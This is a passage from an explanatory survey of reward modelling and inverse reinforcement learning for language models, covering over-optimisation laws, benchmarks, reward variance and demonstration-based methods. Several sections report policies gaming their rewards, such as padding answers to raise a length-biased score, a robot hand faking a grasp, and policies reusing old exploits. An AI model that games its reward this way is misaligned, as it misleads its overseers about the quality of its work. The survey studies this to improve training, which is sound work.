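Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty only made the policy stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

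### How much optimisation a dataset supports

The 2022 formulas don't say how the peak depends on the number of pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule for this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean. A dataset of $M$ pairs contains at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about any others, so it can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from the original can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ either. Together,

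$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies whose gain grows at this rate, so the bound is nearly tight.

The rule implies that returns from more data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The rule also suggests that each doubling of the data justifies optimising further, with the limit on the KL divergence raised by ln 2, or about 0.69.

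They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Another model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, which made 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs and recorded the highest gold score best-of-N reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%. The difference between the two curves was statistically significant only for the larger proxies.

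In a second test, they drew the labels at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favoured the response with the lower gold score. The curve still explained about 95–96% of the variation, but for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ now fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The noisy results support slow growth but don't confirm the exact formula.

These flips are most common when two responses are nearly equal, and they don't consistently favour any feature. The test therefore doesn't cover biases that labellers share, such as a preference for longer responses. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a method that reweights existing samples to approximate KL-penalised training, rather than training a policy with RL.

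### What a simulated judge cannot show

A gold model always gives the same response the same score, whereas real labellers contradict themselves, disagree with one another and have different tastes. Randomly flipping some labels simulates the inconsistency but not the differences in taste.

These experiments also count the gold model's own mistakes as correct. If it overrates long answers, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between what people label as better and what they want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The experiments can't reveal a failure like this because the gold model's score is their only measure of what people want.

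Gold and proxy models may also share errors, since both are language models trained in similar ways. Shared errors don't show up as differences between their scores, so the proxy will seem more reliable than it would if people judged it.

Unlike human labels, the labels in the 2022 experiments were all correct by definition, but the policies still over-optimised. Better labelling alone would therefore not solve the problem.

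### Shortcuts that pass from the reward to the policy

The clearest case of a policy learning a reward model's shortcut involves length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of the NVIDIA report on generative reward models, trained the same policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer and longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The largest reward model also gave the best results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, after a correction for style. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter model than with the 7-billion-parameter one, while results on code hardly differed.

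A policy can also improve on one test and get worse on another. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against five existing reward models. All five raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 24 to between 41 and 52. But four of the five lowered its score on Arena-Hard, from 42 to between 37 and 40, and four lowered its score on FoFo, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The policies may have learned a style that AlpacaEval's judge rates highly, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

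Many developers penalize the policy for length. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with length, even though its reward model comes from the Skywork series trained on 26 million checked pairs. The penalty may be only a precaution. It also works only for a shortcut the developer already knows about.

In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for unknown shortcuts with a method called REFORM. To find good responses with low scores, they start from a policy trained on the preferred responses. At each step, they take the policy's most likely next tokens and choose one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a policy trained on reversed labels and choose tokens that raise the reward. They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the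 reward model fits best, keep the new responses that it ranks wrongly, add them to the training data with the correct rankings, and retrain the model.

The retrained models were more robust on average to padded responses, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine extra mistakes. Policies trained on the retrained BeaverTails model wrote slightly less harmful text, according to an AI judge. REFORM's main weakness is its assumption that a response is good or bad depending on which policy wrote it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new responses, but did not do so because of the cost.

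### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Training a policy to test each reward model is slow, so developers usually rely on benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model puts responses in the right order (its accuracy).

RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors without being influenced by style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has 18,593 prompts. One part of PPE measures agreement with human preferences, and another measures whether the reward model picks correct answers. JudgeBench tests language models that act as judges, using pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

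Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. One part has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model strongly prefers one of them. The best model they list, one of the Skywork models, scored 84% overall but only 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

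A reward model's accuracy predicts its best-of-N results fairly well. Reward models that scored higher on *RM-Bench* chose better answers to code and maths problems, though the test used only one policy. Malik and colleagues also found a strong correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results.

The evidence is weaker for RL. Malik and colleagues describe their benchmark as a helpful signal, but found that a policy could become much worse if the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy's. The PPE researchers ran RLHF with several reward models and found that, among the top ones, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies, possibly because developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench.

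*R-Align* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2* and part of PPE. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's average score on general, science, code and instruction-following tests collapsed.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

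Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it always picks the best response if the reward model orders every response correctly. RL also depends on the distances between scores. It makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely, and reinforces them more strongly the further above the average they score.

Suppose a policy often writes three responses, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is right, but the policy gets almost no push towards the best one. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the same order with 2,500 times the variance. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the minimum training time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so here the minimum is about 14 times longer with the first set of scores. Multiplying those scores by 50 would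 remove the difference in this example. But if the reward model already gives very different scores to responses that the policy almost never writes, the scores of its usual responses can remain close together even after rescaling.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold model. They built one reward model that ordered all responses exactly as the gold model did, but with scores close together. This reward model improved the policy more slowly than several others that were less than 70% accurate on the policy's own responses. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect proxy even worked better than training on the gold scores directly. With longer training, the proxies lost their advantage because the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall.

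After one pass of training, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. The comparison involved only a handful of reward models, including the one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

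Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best choice changed from one policy to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest increase in its own reward but not the best responses, because it was too inaccurate.

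In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which reward errors do harm. Underrating a response that is already worse than the policy's average usually makes little difference, because the policy is moving away from it anyway. Errors about responses that the policy almost never writes also matter little in a short run. That guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so the policy could still find and exploit these errors in a long run.

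Some of a reward model's mistakes help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. If the mediocre answer is better than average, training will make it more common, and because it is already so common, this can keep the excellent one rare for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this. The proofs assume a simplified policy, but Shang and colleagues used them to design versions of accuracy that account for how much each wrong ranking should harm training. These measures usually predicted the quality of real trained policies better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

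### Repairs for faults of any learned reward

Any reward model fitted to limited data will be wrong somewhere, and optimisation will tend to exploit those errors. The same would be true of a reward learned from clicks or a discriminator trained on demonstrations. Scores that are too close together would also slow training, whatever data they came from.

One repair is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several reward models separately and combines their scores. A response that scores well because of one model's error may score lower on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found a benefit in a version of Gao and colleagues' design. Pathmanathan and Huang cite a later study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, or the exploitation of a reward's errors, but don't eliminate it. One would expect this if the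 models learned from the same pairs. If those pairs favour long answers, all the models probably will too, and combining their scores won't remove the bias.

Another repair is to collect new pairs from the policy's own responses, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of text it will have to score. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict the effect of doing this repeatedly. If a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain rises by $\beta d \ln k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would gain about 2.4 times as much. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

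Razin and colleagues measured how such pairs change the reward model. They used pairs written by the policy for some of the training prompts and pairs of UltraFeedback responses for the others. The gold model labelled all the pairs.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
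| Half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| All | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

Training the reward model on the policy's responses for half the prompts brought most of the benefit with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A developer who tested the reward models only on UltraFeedback would have chosen the one trained on none of the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like that, accurate on other text but not on the policy's own, trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

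### Repairs for what pairs leave out

Other faults come from the pairs. A label shows which response won, but not by how much or for what reason.

A margin addresses the missing strength of preference. It changes the loss for a pair to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big),$$

so the preferred response has to win by more when $m$ is larger. If the scores differ by 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart.

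In *ChARM*, a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compute the margin automatically instead of asking labellers how strong their preference is. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it can also estimate how likely each response is. The margin is larger when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. An extra SFT term in the loss preserves the model's ability to estimate these probabilities.

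Adding the margin and the SFT term to the plain Bradley-Terry loss raised agreement with human labels from 56.5% to 68.6% on whether a response suited the character's background, and from 55.1% to 66.4% on how engaging the character was. With the margin alone, the figures were 65.0% and 61.5%. A policy trained with DPO on pairs labelled by the improved reward model also did better, averaging 3.58 on a role-playing benchmark, compared with 3.26 using the Bradley-Terry reward model and 3.25 before training. These gains may not be typical, because the Bradley-Terry model was little better than guessing. The margin also doesn't measure how strongly people care, and it will be wrong if the model assigns a response too high a probability, perhaps because the phrasing is common.

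Written critiques supply the reasons that preference labels leave out. Generative reward models explain their verdicts, but developers often train them only on whether the verdict matches the label. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations with human-written critiques from the HelpSteer3 dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed explanations for 26% of its correct verdicts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so for 44%.

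They therefore gave the reward model a bonus during training if its verdict was correct and its main points matched the human critique. Few datasets include critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for examples without them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. That is still below the 68.7% of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that returns only a number, so writing out reasons doesn't guarantee better judgments. A 32-billion-parameter version of the generative model reached 73.0%, slightly above an ordinary 70-billion-parameter reward model.

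The small gain in accuracy came with a much larger gain in the policy's performance. Wang and colleagues trained one policy against the reward model that had learned from critiques and another against a version that had learned only from labels. The first policy won 52% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter, so padding does not explain its lead. The judges were AI models, and the lead was 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge but only about 6 with Kimi K2.5.

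## Experiments that learn rewards from demonstrations alone

Critiques, margins and fresh labels all require more work from the people who judge responses. Some researchers have tried to do without judges by collecting demonstrations, generating the policy's own answers to the same prompts, and learning a reward from the difference between the two sets.

### The adversarial method

The usual procedure has four steps.

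1. The policy answers prompts for which the developer already has demonstrations.
2. The developer trains a discriminator $D$, which returns the probability that a response came from the expert and not from the policy.
3. Reinforcement learning (RL) moves the policy towards responses with a higher $D$, usually with a KL penalty.
4. The developer refits the discriminator on the policy's new responses and repeats the cycle.

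If $\pi_E$ is the expert's distribution over responses to a prompt and $\pi$ is the policy's, training the discriminator means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log (1 - D(y))\big].$$

Each response $y$ contributes $\pi_E(y) \log D(y) + \pi(y) \log(1 - D(y))$ to this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi_E(y)/D(y) = \pi(y)/(1-D(y))$, so the best possible discriminator satisfies

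$$D(y) = \frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi_E(y) + \pi(y)}, \qquad \log \frac{D(y)}{1 - D(y)} = \log \frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

These log-odds are, up to a constant, the scores that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from pairs in which the demonstration is always preferred to the policy's answer.

Suppose the discriminator's only input is whether a doctor's answer asks about other medicines. If 30% of the expert's responses and 10% of the policy's ask, then $D$ is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, for a response that asks, and the log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10. For a response that doesn't ask, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. With the log-odds as its reward, the policy will learn to ask more often. If it overshoots and asks 60% of the time, a refitted discriminator gives asking log-odds of −0.69, so the policy learns to ask less often. When the policy asks 30% of the time, as the expert does, the refitted reward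 for asking is zero. Without refitting, the reward for asking would stay at 1.10, and the policy would end up asking in nearly every answer.

The log-odds, averaged over the policy's own responses, equal $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$, which reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy matches the expert. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, contrast maximising this quantity with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$. SFT heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to anything the expert wrote, so a small model spreads its probability over the expert's whole range, including parts it handles badly. The adversarial method penalises the policy for writing things the expert would not, so the policy tends to settle on the part of the range it can reproduce. The adversarial method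 also trains the policy on its own text, whereas in SFT the policy always continues the expert's words and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Ho and Ermon published the method in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They adapted it from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce data that a classifier can't distinguish from real data. GAIL scores every action in every situation, which for a language model would mean every token, while most later methods for language models score whole responses. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, note that GAIL's original reward was $-\log(1-D)$, whereas they use $\log D$. When $D$ is 0.75, the first is 1.39 and the second is −0.29. Both rise with $D$, so best-of-N would choose the same response with either, but RL also depends on the distances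 between scores.

A weakness of this method is that the discriminator learns any difference between the two sets of answers, whether or not it matters. If the expert writes "whilst" and the policy writes "while", the discriminator rewards "whilst". The experiments below differ mainly in how they stop it from rewarding such irrelevant differences.

### Contrasting a model with its own earlier version

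Sun and van der Schaar used the prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 42,700 for helpfulness and 25,600 for harmlessness. The policies were a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness and the much older GPT-2 for harmlessness.

Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned the GPT-2 policy on GPT-4's answers, then trained a discriminator to tell the fine-tuned policy's answers from those of the same policy before fine-tuning. They did not train the discriminator on GPT-4's answers directly, because these differ from GPT-2's in verbs, formatting and much else that has nothing to do with harm. The two versions of the policy share an architecture and most of what they learned in pretraining, so they should differ mostly in what the demonstrations taught. A perfect discriminator would return the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which DPO treats as a reward.

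They considered the full adversarial loop too unstable and computationally demanding for language models, so they fitted the discriminator once and used it to select the best of N responses. It selected better responses than discriminators trained directly on the demonstrations. They also compared it with an ordinary reward model trained on human preference pairs from HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 as the judge.

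| Best-of-N with the discriminator, compared with | Helpfulness: won / tied / lost | Harmlessness: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned policy alone | 93% / 4% / 3% | 68% / 15% / 18% |
| Best-of-N with the preference-trained reward model | 32% / 30% / 38% | 42% / 35% / 23% |

The discriminator did slightly worse than the preference-trained model on helpfulness and better on harmlessness, without any labels. That is a good result, but the two sources of data were not equally good. The demonstrations came from GPT-4, while the preference pairs came from crowd workers choosing between the answers of weaker models, and auditors have questioned many of those choices. Another result in the paper suggests that the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning on the responses crowd workers preferred barely improved the policy, while fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers improved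 it considerably. GPT-4 also judged the policies, and it may have favoured those that had learned to write like it.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), Zeng, Liu and colleagues retrain the reward model as the policy changes. They look for the reward whose best KL-penalised policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The resulting update raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's current answers, much as Ziebart and colleagues adjusted the weights for their taxi drivers. In practice, they pair each demonstration with an answer from the current policy, mark the demonstration as the winner, and train with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

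Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds of this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using demonstrations from UltraChat, a public dataset of dialogues. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten by an AI judge, rose from 5.4 to 6.6. An earlier method called SPIN builds the same kind of pairs but trains the policy on them with DPO, without a separate reward model. The policy trained with SPIN scored 6.2 after one round but fell to 3.3 after the second.

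The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56% to 70%. Accuracy rose from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning, but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, which is no better than guessing. This may be because neither polite dialogues nor the policy's answers to the same prompts contained many harmful responses, so the reward model had little chance to learn how bad they are.

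In a second experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using demonstrations written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's win rate against the larger one rose from 24% after SFT to 33% after the additional training. Other researchers had trained the larger model with RLHF on human preference pairs, so human preferences had shaped the demonstrations even though the smaller model was not trained on preference labels.

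### Limiting what the discriminator can see

Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, instead uses a discriminator whose only input is eight numbers describing the response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, both from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the response's length, and the share of the text devoted to each of five topics. A standard statistical method identifies the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and anyone can read the weight on each term directly.

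Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1 to HH-RLHF prompts as demonstrations. GPT-5.1 was instructed to write half of them for adults and half for children, with stricter limits for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but both shared a single policy. The researchers refitted the discriminators throughout training, weighting recent responses and the original data equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each pair of responses in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, they counted the comparison as a tie and excluded it from the win rate.

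The table gives win rates against the original policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. DPO used pairs in which GPT-5.1's answer was always preferred to the policy's. The "direct" method skipped the discriminator and used the average of the two Gemma scores as the reward.

| Further training | Starting from the original policy | Starting from the SFT policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
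| Direct | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than SFT alone, but adding it to SFT gave the highest win rate for both adults and children. The combination's lead over DPO is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly and the two policies were never compared directly. Maximising the Gemma scores directly made the SFT policy worse. GPT-5.1's answers don't have the highest possible scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a policy trained to maximise both can move away from GPT-5.1's balance between them.

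The results were different for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same demonstrations. SFT had almost no effect, with a win rate of 50.1%. PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, but the direct method reached 75.9%, so an AI judge's opinion was a better reward than the discriminator for one of the two models tested. In a third test, the Qwen policy was trained on 4,000 DeepSeek-V3.2 answers to UltraFeedback prompts. PARED worked better without SFT (71.7%) than with it (66.6%), and both beat SFT alone (56.1%).

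The discriminator was much less useful for choosing among finished answers. Wiliński and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and compared the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. Excluding ties, the top response won 58.2% of the comparisons. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is compatible with no benefit. The same discriminators were still good at their original task. Given one answer by GPT-5.1 and one by GPT-OSS-20B, they scored GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

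Part of the explanation may be that the 16 candidates were very similar. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the discriminators had also learned to recognise GPT-5.1. When both answers came from GPT-5.1, one written with the special instructions and one without, the overall figure fell from about 87% to 68%. Much of the difference between the demonstrations and the policy's answers therefore probably came from the use of two different models rather than from the special instructions.

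### A policy that learned to write too much

Because the weights are visible, Wiliński and colleagues could see a policy exploit one of them. They fitted the discriminators once, froze them, and trained the SFT policy against them. Both discriminators gave length a positive weight, and the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen discriminators scored the policy's answers above those of the expert, GPT-5.1, about 92% of the time, but the policy's win rate against the original model had fallen from 79.0% to 58.1%.

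With refitting, the average length ended at 648 tokens and the win rate at 85.8%. In a direct comparison, this policy beat the one trained with frozen discriminators 84% of the time. Frozen discriminators are subject to the same kind of over-optimisation as rewards learned from preference pairs. To correct a preference-trained reward model, a developer needs new labels on the policy's latest answers, whereas correcting a discriminator takes only the answers, since it is already known who wrote them.

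Leaving length out of the features worked about as well. Without it, the SFT policy reached 83.7% with frozen discriminators and 84.6% with refitting. Starting from the original policy, the seven-feature version with refitting also reached 84.6%, compared with 72.1% for the eight-feature version, though Gemini judged the two versions in separate batches. Refitting is more valuable when the developer doesn't know which feature is a shortcut, because a known shortcut can be removed.

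One measurement makes it harder to explain why PARED improved the SFT policy. If the method works by imitation, training should move the policy's features closer to those of the demonstrations. When training began from the original Qwen policy, a standard measure of this distance did fall, by 69%. But when training began from the SFT policy, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.008 to 0.024, even as the win rate rose. Some of the change was due to length, since the responses ended up longer than the demonstrations. AI judges often favour longer answers, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge.

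The claim that PARED needs no preference annotations also needs qualifying. Its users don't collect preferences for the task, but preferences could still enter in two ways: OpenAI used human ratings to train the models that wrote the demonstrations, and two of the eight features are the opinions of an AI judge. An experiment with human demonstrations and only countable features, such as length and topic, would be a stricter test of what can be learned from demonstrations alone.

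### A critic that compares two answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) present RARO, a method that uses a language model as the discriminator, or critic. The critic reads a question and two answers in full, one from the expert and one from the policy. It writes out its reasoning, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. RL trains both the critic and the policy. On the mathematical tasks, they earn the following rewards.

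| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's therefore does best to declare a tie. Late in training, once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic without this option would have to guess, and the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random for equally good work. When the critic declares a tie, the policy always receives 0.6. In one run, the share of ties settled at about 70%.

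The policy and the critic are the same network with different prompts, which saves memory. Half of the critic's training pairs use answers from earlier in training. Without them, the policy can cycle through old exploits that the critic no longer detects, and never improve.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the policy has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and the demonstrations were the correct final answers without working. For the third task, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each one. GPT-5 then judged whether the policy's poem or the original was better.

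| Task and policy size | Before training | SFT | RARO | RL with a verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Win rate against the original poem, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, the RARO policy learned to search by trial and error, which it had not learned from imitation. It tried combinations, noted whether each was too high or too low, and moved on, in one case finding the solution on the twentieth attempt. Its accuracy rose from 33% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61% with 4,096. The SFT model's accuracy stayed at 40.7% at every limit, so it did better than RARO at the smallest one. RARO's improvement with more tokens supports one of the main arguments for learning a reward, that a policy can search for its own route to a good answer.

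The two mathematical results are weaker evidence about learning values from behaviour than they may seem, because the expert's answer is correct in both tasks. For DeepMath in particular, a critic that compares the policy's final answer with the expert's does nearly the same job as a program that checks answers against a key. RARO shows that a model can learn this job without being told the rule, but only imperfectly, since the verifiable reward scored almost nine points higher.

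Poetry is a better test, because people wrote the demonstrations and there is no answer key. RARO's win rate was about four times that of SFT, the best of the other methods at this size. It was still far below the roughly 50% expected of a policy that GPT-5 rated equal to the poets. Training was also less stable than in mathematics. The policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, as did the quality of the poems, though the poems improved overall. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the test used only 256 prompts and one judge, which had also written the prompts.

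Cai and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath. SFT scored 35.7% in the same setting.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason first | 35.9% |
| No answers from earlier in training | 35.4% |

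Each figure has a standard error of almost two points, so the first two changes may have made no real difference. The other three removed most or all of the advantage over SFT. A critic that didn't reason first eventually declared every comparison a tie, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. When the critic saw one answer at a time, the policy's rewards became much noisier. Without the earlier answers, the critic's performance began to fluctuate widely after about 300 steps, and it too ended up declaring only ties.

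After training, the critic can also choose among several of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, this raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on DeepMath from 58% to 68%. The critic had trained only on pairs containing an expert's answer, so at least some of what it learned carries over to pairs without one.

The extra computation per training step was moderate, at 15% on Countdown and 32% on DeepMath, but RARO needed more steps than training with a verifiable reward. Training the largest policy also took 32 high-end processors, compared with eight for SFT. Cai and colleagues add that it is hard to say what the critic rewards. The critic explains each verdict, but what it rewards changes during training and can't be reduced to a short list of criteria. PARED's criteria are easy to understand, but it can't reward anything outside them.

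### Rewards for steps of reasoning

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) wanted a reward that applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. Their discriminator can score every token of a solution, every fifteenth token, or only the last one.

They also changed which texts count as expert. The positive examples are the expert's solutions, plus any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the policy's other solutions, plus copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Both the policy's style and the expert's style therefore appear in the positive and the negative examples, so style is a poor predictor of the label.

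The method's performance depended mostly on comparing final answers with the expert's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions written by people, a 3-billion-parameter policy reached 56% accuracy with the comparison and 31% without it. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers because it uses only the demonstrations. But when a problem has one right answer, checking a solution against an expert's correct answer is a form of verification. The comparison would not work for a task like writing a condolence letter, which has no single right answer.

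The experiments covered three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on GSM8K, a set of medical exam questions and a broad test of academic subjects. The method beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, counting the best of the three scoring densities for each case. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86%, compared with 70% for SFT. Ordinary RL with known answers beat the method in all nine cases, by one to five points.

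Scoring more tokens usually made training worse. On GSM8K, the same Qwen model reached 86% accuracy when the discriminator scored only the last token, 79% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues blame the discriminator's mistakes, which affect the reward more when there are more scores. In some of these runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

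The learned rewards also helped to choose among solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases, though often by only two or three points. Using rewards learned with other models, including on other datasets, to rank a Qwen model's solutions helped in all 18 combinations tested, by up to 13 points. The discriminators would probably not have transferred so well if they had learned only to recognise one expert's style on one kind of problem.

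The dense rewards could also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the drop came within one token of the error in 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the planted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, the same kinds of error the discriminator had seen in training. Mistakes in a model's natural reasoning can be much harder to detect.

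### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

The expert can also be an already trained model. An auditor could apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to a chatbot's outputs to infer what it learned to pursue.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on a reward they already knew. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing text from each model before and after this training. The recovered reward was a linear function of the model's internal representation of a text. The training loss penalised errors twice as steeply when toxic text scored higher than non-toxic text, because that is the more dangerous mistake.

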